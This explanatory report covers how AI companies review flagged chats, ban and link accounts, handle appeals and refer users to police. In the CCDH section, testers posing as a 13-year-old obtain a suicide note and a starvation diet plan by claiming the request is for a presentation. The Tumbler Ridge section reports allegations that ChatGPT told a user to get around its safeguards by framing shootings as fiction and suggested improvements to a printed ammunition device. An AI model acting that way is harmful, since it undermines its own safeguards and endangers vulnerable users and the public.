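Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 chats and each call 10 of them harmful, but only 5 are the same chats. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both consider harmless, so their observed agreement is 90%. Two people who each picked 10 chats at random would agree on 82% of the chats on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a fairer measure here than the 90% figure, because each reviewer agreed with only half of the other's harmful verdicts.

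Recent studies have measured how much people agree when they judge several kinds of content. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) had pairs of native speakers label 300 videos. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had people judge the output of AI models for harm in general, and *DisaBench* (2026) had them judge it for harm to disabled people. Tonneau and colleagues measured agreement on tweets.

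| What people judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Bluesky post was safe | *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | 0.81 |
| How harmful an AI model's reply was | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 0.80 |
| Whether a tweet was adult content | Tonneau and colleagues | 0.71 |
| Whether a hateful tweet was violent | Tonneau and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neither | Tonneau and colleagues | 0.50 |
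| Whether a TikTok video was harmful | *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* | 0.42 (France) to 0.65 (Italy) |
| Whether an AI model's reply harmed disabled people | *DisaBench* | 0.31 |
| Whether a tweet was a scam | Tonneau and colleagues | 0.25 |

The studies used slightly different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall range is wide. People agree fairly well about pornography and poorly about scams, even though whether something is a scam might seem the more factual question. Agreement about scams was low partly because scams were rare in the sample. The tweets' labellers gave the same answer about scams more than 97% of the time, but almost all of those answers were "no".

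Disputed cases also contain a lot of the harm. In *DisaBench*, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 replies, and an additional rater judged 57 of those 143 harmful. Of the replies the raters agreed on, about 67 were harmful. A company that acted only when its reviewers agreed would therefore have missed 46% of the harmful replies.

The same study found that raters put categories of harm in almost exactly the same order but disagreed about how severe each one was. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4. Each rater also gave the highest scores to categories that matched their own disability. If each reviewer on a trust and safety team grades severity alone, a case's grade may depend on who reviews it. Asking reviewers which of two cases is worse would probably give more consistent answers.

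Most of the people in these studies were researchers or annotators, not staff who had spent months applying one company's rules. Training probably raises agreement. But the studies mostly used short items, and two reviewers reading a conversation of several hundred messages have many more chances to notice different things.

A company can reduce errors by giving a case to more than one reviewer. If each reviewer is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 94% of the time. Three readings cost three times as much as one, so this makes sense for a decision to call the police but not for a spam ban. The gain is also smaller in practice, because reviewers who learned the same rules tend to make the same mistakes. If their training manual wrongly lists a slang word as a threat, all three will agree on the wrong answer.

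### How software influences a reviewer

Reviewers know that software has flagged a case before they read it, so they may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Psychologists have studied this tendency in pilots and doctors. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.91 for violence, for example, might read an angry joke as a plan for violence.

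False alarms can push reviewers in the opposite direction, toward dismissing cases too quickly. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 1,086 cases reached reviewers and 86 were real threats. A reviewer who dismissed every case without reading it would be right 92% of the time and would miss every threat. Even a conscientious reviewer may start to skim after forty harmless cases in a row.

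It isn't clear which effect is stronger among people who review chats, but a company could test this with its own staff. It could give 100 old cases in which the software was wrong to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the software's score. If 40% of the verdicts in that group repeat the software's mistake, compared with 15% in the other group, seeing the score caused the 25-percentage-point difference. The company could then hide the score until reviewers have recorded their own opinions.

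Reviewers may find a written explanation for a flag more persuasive than a number. Reasoning models' explanations sometimes rely on rules that aren't in the policy, and a tired reviewer may not check.

Software also influences reviewers by choosing what they see. Many systems send people the cases a model is least confident about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about the posts people disagree on, such as satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs. Reviewers would then spend their time on cases where the model is unsure, while the software would decide the ones that most need human judgment. The paper measures disagreement among one group of raters, and another community might dispute different posts.

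*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit's moderators, found that disputed content is also harder for AI models. Together, the two papers suggest that models are less accurate on disputed cases and may not identify them as difficult.

An alternative is to look for disagreement directly. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has a model judge the same text under five different prompts and treats more disagreement among its answers as a sign that people would disagree too. The study tests this on hate speech examples with separate ratings from each annotator, and treats the quarter with the most human disagreement as the texts to send for review. It acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for priority. For example, everybody would agree about a plain death threat, but it should still go to a person at once.

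### How the work affects reviewers

Reading about abuse and violence all day can make people ill. Shulruff and Menking distinguish several conditions in their review of earlier research. People with secondary traumatic stress develop symptoms similar to those of a victim they empathise with. Vicarious trauma gradually changes a person's beliefs, such as whether other people can be trusted. Burnout combines exhaustion with detachment and a sense of achieving little, and it can come from bad working conditions as well as from the material.

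The best-known research on front-line moderators, by Gillespie (2019) and Roberts (2021), found that quotas, accuracy targets, low pay and a lack of support made the effects of the content on them worse. A 2025 study by Gauthier and colleagues compared moderators in the United States with an international group and similarly found that the risk to their mental health depended on their working conditions and how they responded to stress, as well as on what they had seen.

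Many companies rely on tools that blur or shrink images to protect moderators. In a 2023 study by Spence and colleagues, moderators who handled child sexual abuse material felt that such tools got in the way of their work. They found it more helpful to talk to colleagues, keep work separate from home and have others recognise that the job mattered. Many found it hard to talk to anyone but colleagues, because they worried about upsetting friends or even therapists. Blurring is also of little use to people who review chats, since they have to read the words.

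Reviewers of chats carry a further burden because their decisions may affect whether someone gets hurt. Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals in 2025, some of whom worked for AI companies. The interviewees described the weight of responsibility, the speed of the work and the difficulty of applying written policies to situations they don't quite fit.

Shulruff and Menking's own interviews give a more positive picture. Their 47 interviewees were motivated by a wish to protect people, the intellectual difficulty of the work and good colleagues. Shulruff and Menking argue that emotion is part of professionals' skill, since empathy and curiosity help them understand what a user means. This is plausible for chats, where meaning depends heavily on tone. However, most of the interviewees were managers or directors, nearly three quarters had at least ten years of experience,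 and all but two still worked in the technology sector. The interviews therefore mostly missed people who had left because the work harmed them.

Researchers can learn from interviews what hurts moderators, but to establish how many suffer lasting harm, they would have to follow a large group from their first day, including those who resign. This harm matters for users too, because common responses to trauma include numbness, exhaustion and difficulty with complexity. A reviewer with those symptoms is more likely to miss a message that changes the meaning of a conversation.

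### Outsourcing and pay

Like the social media companies, OpenAI used contractors in a country with lower wages before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya were paid less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text so that engineers could train a filter to make the chatbot less toxic. The workers faced material similar to what case reviewers see, though they were not judging ChatGPT users' cases.

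Reviewers' wages strongly affect how much human review a company will pay for. A ten-minute review costs $5 if the reviewer earns $30 an hour and about 33 cents if she earns $2, so the same budget covers fifteen times as many cases at the lower wage. But the cheaper reviews may be less accurate. Contractors who must meet a quota have a reason to stop reading early, and a reviewer in another country may not recognise a local insult or the name of a school.

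Outsourcing can also separate the people who see a problem from those who can fix it. A contractor may be the first to notice that a new slang term for a drug keeps getting past the classifier, but have no direct contact with the engineers. In its April statement, OpenAI calls its reviewers "trained personnel", which could mean employees or contractors. The advertised duties of its Dublin analyst include working with outside vendors, which suggests that contractors do at least part of the operational work.

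### The privacy of chats that staff read

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. A user who discusses an abortion, an affair or a plan to leave a violent husband may be badly hurt if a stranger reads the conversation, even if the stranger never repeats it, and a leak would be much worse.

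Most of the people whose chats a safety reviewer reads have done nothing wrong. In the example with 100 million conversations a day, reviewers read 1,086 (about one in 92,000), and 1,000 of those are harmless. A crime novelist, a nurse or a survivor of an assault is far more likely to trigger a flag than someone who uses the chatbot for recipes.

Review may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with suicidal thoughts might stop writing if they suspect an employee is reading, and the chatbot then couldn't suggest a crisis line.

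OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection rules. When reviewers find signs that a teenager is in acute distress, the company may notify the parents, but it gives them only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. These limits are sensible, but users have to take them largely on trust because OpenAI's statement describes no outside check on whether staff respect them.

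Privacy conflicts with fairness to the user. A reviewer who saw only the flagged message would learn less about the user's private life, but she would be more likely to ban a novelist by mistake because she couldn't see the earlier chapters. Removing human reviewers would keep people from reading users' conversations, but it would leave bans and calls to the police to software that is usually wrong about rare harms. A reasonable compromise is to show the reviewer a little of the conversation at first and let her open more when she records a reason, which would also create a log that an auditor could check.

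### Reading chats to improve the model

AI companies also pay people to read chats so they can improve their models' replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents showed contractors training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. This work can make a chatbot safer, but the contractors assess the model's replies rather than users' conduct.

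| | Safety review | Project Lily |
|---|---|---|
| Why staff read the chat | To decide whether a user broke the rules or is dangerous | To improve the model's replies |
| Which chats they read | Those that software or a report has flagged | A large stream of ordinary users' prompts |
| Whether they can identify the user | The company must be able to, so that it can act on the account | They see no username, but the text may contain clues |
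| What can happen to the user | A warning, a ban or a referral | Nothing directly |

The justification for reading users' conversations is weaker in Project Lily. A safety reviewer opens a conversation because there is some evidence of danger. A contractor who rates replies could often learn as much from conversations that volunteers had agreed to share, so it is harder to argue that the company needs to use chats from people who don't know they are being read. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't realise contractors were reading them.

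OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information before contractors read conversations, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. Removing a name doesn't help much if the conversation mentions a rare illness, a small town and the user's job.

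404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have switched on a setting, and said that it removes account identifiers beforehand. Google's Gemini chatbot displays a line saying that people review some saved chats.

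European law may require more than a help page. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone from it. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell users when it collected their conversations, even if no contractor could work out who wrote them. The ruling did not concern OpenAI, and a court would still have to consider what the company had told its users.

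An opt-in setting such as Anthropic's suits reviews meant to improve the model, because the company can do that with the chats of users who agree. It would not work for safety review, since anyone planning an attack could leave it off. A contractor reviewing chats to improve the model may still come across a threat. For example, while rating a reply about train timetables, she may notice that the user intends to push someone in front of a train. She can't see who the user is, so she needs a quick way to pass the conversation to the safety team, whose staff can find the account.

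## How accounts are warned, banned and investigated, and how users appeal

After a safety team judges what a user did, it chooses a response, which is usually mild. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply, and bans people for egregious behaviour only in "a very limited set of circumstances". The choice also depends on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and whether the user has broken the rules before.

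### From a refusal to a ban

The table lists the possible actions from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Action | What it achieves | What it costs a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds one answer | They must rephrase the question or look elsewhere |
| Warning | Tells the user where the limit is and starts a record | Worry, and a record that may count against them later |
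| Ending the chat | Interrupts someone who keeps pressing the model | They must start again in a new chat |
| Limits on features | Stops a chat or custom chatbot from spreading | They can't share their work |
| Temporary suspension | Interrupts the user for longer and gives staff time to investigate | They lose access, perhaps on the day of a deadline |
| Ban | Ends the use of that account | They lose the service and perhaps saved work |
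| Ban on linked accounts | Stops the user from switching to a spare account | Relatives or colleagues may lose access too |

Warnings suit people who didn't know the rule. In 2024 OpenAI's automated system sent warnings as an account's violations added up, and the company could close the account if the violations continued. Trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that counted towards a closure. Warnings are less useful against people who mean harm, because they show them which requests the company can detect.

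In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI said it immediately banned anyone who uploaded or requested child sexual abuse material. Its newer warning screens and 24-hour suspensions limit the damage when a classifier is wrong. A user who posted *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)* on OpenAI's forum suspected that instructions telling a moderation bot which messages to delete had triggered the ban. Nobody has confirmed this account, but the mistake is plausible, since instructions for removing abuse have to describe it.

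If one of a hospital's 500 employees misuses a model, banning the hospital also cuts off 499 others who did nothing wrong. OpenAI therefore tells developers when one of their users tries to make child abuse material, and lets them ban that user first. It bans the developer only if the problem persists. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends scrambled user identifiers, as Anthropic does. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. It can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members can request a review.

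Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their accounts or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This makes a wrongful ban much less harmful to someone who keeps a year of research notes in a chatbot.

### When a ban hides a dangerous person

A banned user may still carry out his plan, and the company can no longer see what he is doing. He may move to another company's chatbot, or to an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody will flag him. If the company had left his account open, his later messages might have revealed a date or target that justified calling the police. He may also open a second account unnoticed, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, according to ASIS International.

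Defenders of bans can reply that an open account keeps helping the user. A model that refuses to explain how to tamper with brakes may still answer a question about when a late shift ends. The company would also be knowingly serving someone it believed was dangerous.

A company can also ban a user and call the police on the same day, so it loses nothing by banning him once it has enough evidence for a referral. The objection matters in cases that worry reviewers but fall short of that standard. Keeping 1,000 such accounts open and reading each for ten minutes a day would take 28 more reviewers. Without them, the users keep their access and the company learns nothing about them.

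Observation can be valuable, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, and could follow it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether it delayed any bans to keep watching. Any delay would have hurt Anthropic commercially, but delaying action against a violent user could lead to someone's death.

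An immediate ban makes sense for a scammer, who needs the product to write his messages. Waiting is easier to justify when a user is frightening but gets no practical help from the model. The company could then make the model stricter with him and set a deadline, perhaps two days, by which an investigator must refer him, ban him or clear him.

### Catching banned users who come back

OpenAI's investigators look for people who open new accounts after being banned for illegal activity. Anthropic connected the accounts in the copying campaigns through their IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), payment methods, timing and request metadata (the technical details sent with each message). A company may also recognise a device.

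All of these signals can point to innocent people. Families share tablets and payment cards, and thousands of students may use one university's internet connection. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them open new accounts. A check for devices the banned people used flags 1,200 of the 2,000, but it also flags 1,000 relatives, flatmates and people who bought a used phone.

| Evidence required | Returning users caught | Innocent people caught | Precision | Recall |
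|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same device | 1,200 | 1,000 | 55% | 60% |
| Same device and same payment card | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |

Requiring both signals spares 900 innocent people but lets another 600 banned users back in. The users who escape both checks are also likely to be the most careful. A match is therefore a good reason to examine the new account's activity, but a weak reason to close the account immediately.

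A determined user can change most of these signals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes people who used foreign phone numbers, switched between accounts and hid their locations with VPNs, which route internet traffic through another computer. In the copying campaigns, one reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one replaced it.

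Many people use a VPN for privacy or for work, so treating every VPN as suspicious would flag legitimate users. When customers question a suspicious activity alert, OpenAI asks whether they were using a VPN and warns that sharing an account may trigger alerts. In a forum thread called *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a user wrote that a second account on the same email domain was immediately locked or deleted. If OpenAI did link the accounts by domain, the same method could catch strangers who work for the same employer.

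### Judging a conversation and investigating a network

An investigator who suspects a network has to establish whether many accounts are working together, whereas a reviewer reading one conversation tries to work out what one person meant. Each message from a network may be harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any office worker might write that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are evidence that the accounts are coordinated.

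Much of the other evidence is outside the company's product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI traced them to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English comments, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. They also used VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

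The operators' tasks overlapped. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels were doing. Both also produced material about the institute. OpenAI concludes that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It doesn't disclose whether IP addresses or payment details also connected the accounts, so outsiders can check only part of its reasoning.

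The investigators then examined the institute's website, which listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of the 36 articles they checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so someone had probably machine-translated the text from Russian or another Slavic language. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

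ChatGPT had not written the website's articles, so a reviewer would have had to read the website to learn what was being advertised. The chats alone showed people advertising a think tank, which is ordinary marketing apart from the instructions to hide their origins.

OpenAI judged the campaign's effect with the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. Its six categories measure how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Most of the institute's posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which means it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. That seems reasonable, though some followers may be fake, and follower counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

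A few real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Banning the accounts took away the operators' writing tool but could not remove the website or the Telegram channels.

### One account and seventy websites

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a larger network that reached fewer people. About 70 websites posed as independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and matching accounts on X. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared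 hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the network Category Two.

The same report gives a higher rating, Category Four, to an operation that used one account. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic produced scripts that a radio station broadcast daily. The number of accounts or websites in a network is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Anthropic learned of this user through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and then confirmed the lead on its own.

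Threat reports are better evidence of how these operations work than of how common they are. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to report, and companies can't report networks they haven't detected.

### How companies share signals

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages. Each company then sees only part of what they do. Anthropic published some of the 70 websites' addresses and some of the X accounts, along with a technical identifier that tied the network to one account, and made the full list available separately. X could use the list to find accounts that Anthropic cannot close. In the copying campaigns, Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, other companies' observations supported Anthropic's conclusions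 about who was responsible.

Website addresses quickly stop being useful, since a new one costs a few dollars and a published list warns the operators to move. Habits such as publishing the same story on many sites within minutes are harder to change. Anthropic has built detectors for the behaviour of both networks. Sharing can also harm innocent customers. If one company wrongly lists someone's email address, several others may close that person's accounts without seeing the original evidence.

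### What happens when users report something

Users can report content inside ChatGPT or through a web form. OpenAI aims to review reports as quickly as possible and tells people "as appropriate" whether it acted. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about illegal content. Article 16 requires services that store users' content to accept reports, confirm receipt and tell whoever filed the report about the decision.

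The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online abuse, tested OpenAI's form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers posed as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, to open an account, and used a VPN to appear to be in Ireland. On 16 September they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation. Its responses included a fictional suicide note and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day.

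The researchers picked the 20 most harmful replies, reported each one separately the next day and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered one report, after seven days. Its answer didn't identify which report it concerned or address the chatbot's behaviour. *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the findings that October. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings.

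The test shows that a 13-year-old who reported replies such as a fictional suicide note could wait two weeks without learning whether anyone had looked at most of the reports. But all twenty reports came from one account on one day, so they are closer to a single trial than to twenty. If OpenAI's system merged them into one case, OpenAI may have meant one answer to cover them all. The test also can't show whether staff read the reports or used them to improve the model. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law either, because a fictional suicide note can be dangerous to a child without being illegal.

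### Notices and appeals

OpenAI tells banned users to check the email notice they received for the reason and next steps. The email contains an appeal link, and the company offers a separate form to people who can't open it. But on its moderation page, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that a human agent reviewed appeals against account closures. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in and fills out a form to appeal, and the company's Safeguards team can investigate. Anthropic says on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal.

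In June 2026, a software fault caused OpenAI to suspend some users incorrectly. According to a copy of the company's status notice, Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), OpenAI restored their accounts and emailed them within three hours. But Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that people who had appealed before the repair stayed banned. Madbaron had also appealed and believed that software had rejected the appeal.

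OpenAI's support staff replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. They said they could not reverse a final decision or start a second review. An outsider can't tell which version is right, but making appeals final is risky during a fault, because the first review may rely on the same faulty data as the ban. A company could avoid this by reopening every appeal it rejected while the fault lasted.

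European law gives some users stronger rights. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that stores users' content and closes an account over that content must explain the facts, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions aren't binding.

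It is less clear whether these rights cover a private chat. Article 17 applies to hosting services, while Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the custom chatbots they build. That would support a right to reasons for a ban, but not necessarily a right to complain about it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be within the law's scope.

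The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks and undergo independent audits from January 2027. They see a case for including the chat function in those risk assessments, whereas The Next Web reports that the designation does not cover it. Either way, the new duties concern risks across the whole service, so they don't determine whether a banned user can demand a review of the ban.

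### How many bans companies reverse

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The table combines its February 2025, August 2025 and late 2025 figures with the latest ones from its Transparency Hub (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
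| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so they might include large numbers of automatically created accounts, or users in countries where Claude isn't available. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more generous, or that more of the people it banned by mistake appealed. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

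The 10.6% covers only bans that were appealed, and almost 97% of banned accounts never appealed. If every unappealed ban was right and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 bans were wrong. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much nearer the lower figure, since a spammer who loses 500 accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people also don't appeal, because they give up or never see the notice.

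OpenAI's public counts are harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but OpenAI publishes data on account restrictions and complaints in separate EU reports, where it counts warnings as suspensions.

Either company could estimate how many of its bans were wrong by rechecking a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If Anthropic's staff reviewed 1,000 of these and found 20 mistakes, that would suggest about 220,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million that were not appealed. That is five times as many as its appeals process corrected.

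## When a company tells police, families or child-protection bodies

A company sometimes tells an outsider about a user, for one of three reasons. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. Police and courts ask for information about particular users. A company may also contact the police unasked if its staff believe a user is going to hurt someone.

| Disclosure | Who starts it | Must the company do it? | OpenAI's latest count |
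|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse report | The company | Yes, under US law | 126,597 reports, January–June 2026 |
| Answer to an official request | Police, a court or another agency | Usually, if the request is legally valid | 794 requests, January–June 2026 |
| Referral over a threat of violence | The company | Not under US law | More than 200 referrals, July–September 2026 |

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

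Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a company must report such material as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. It can include the image or message, details that identify the user, and the user's location. The center then forwards it to police in the US or abroad. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated failures.

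The law doesn't require companies to search for the material. A company that never scanned its users' uploads would have little to report, so it would look better in the statistics than one that scans everything.

OpenAI made about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026, with roughly one piece of content per report. Its totals don't show how many users were involved, since one person can trigger many reports, or how many reports led to an arrest or the rescue of a child.

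A report's usefulness depends on what it contains. A photograph that police have known about for ten years is evidence of possession, but a new one may show a child who is still being abused. If the picture is AI-generated, detectives may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist. OpenAI's new image classifier could help because it indicates whether an abusive image may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that tested the tool early, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. That is good evidence that the flags are accurate, but it doesn't show what police achieve with them. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to laws and company practices so that investigators can act on reports faster.

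OpenAI treats people who look for abusive material somewhat differently from those who upload it. Those who look for it get the warning screen and the 24-hour suspension, and the company may report them to the authorities if they keep trying. This gives them a chance to seek help before they have obtained any images, but it relies on the software to distinguish a first attempt from an established habit.

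### Answers to official requests

OpenAI (2026) sets out its rules for official requests for user data in a policy that took effect on 1 January. An American agency needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get account information, and a warrant or its equivalent to get chats. OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or the notice could put someone in danger. If police ask, it preserves data for 90 days to give them time to get a warrant.

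OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The officer requesting it must explain why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would help. The table combines the totals for early 2026 with OpenAI's report for the previous six months.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Requests where OpenAI disclosed data | January–June 2026 |
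|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Chats and other content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Emergency requests nearly tripled, although the numbers are small. OpenAI received ten in late 2025 and disclosed data for only one. In the other nine cases, the officer may not have shown that there was an emergency, or OpenAI may have found no matching account.

Police make these requests when they already suspect something. A detective searching for a missing girl, for example, can ask what she told ChatGPT the night before. But police can only learn about a user they have never heard of through a referral.

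### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some employees thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

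The two sides disagree about how clear the warning was. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, the province of British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI says the case didn't meet its standard for a referral.

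Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. At least 25 other people were wounded, and she killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. It found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported that account to the police too.

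What ChatGPT told her is also in dispute. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that the chatbot advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggested improvements.

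OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. In its court filing, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help in at least 500 replies. It adds that her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about updates in late 2025 and said she would switch to another AI model.

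Both accounts could be true, since a model that refuses 1,800 prompts may still answer others. The refusals help OpenAI's case as evidence that the model often declined to help, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign that software can detect by counting them.

### How the test for a referral changed

In 2025, OpenAI's test was whether there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence may happen soon.

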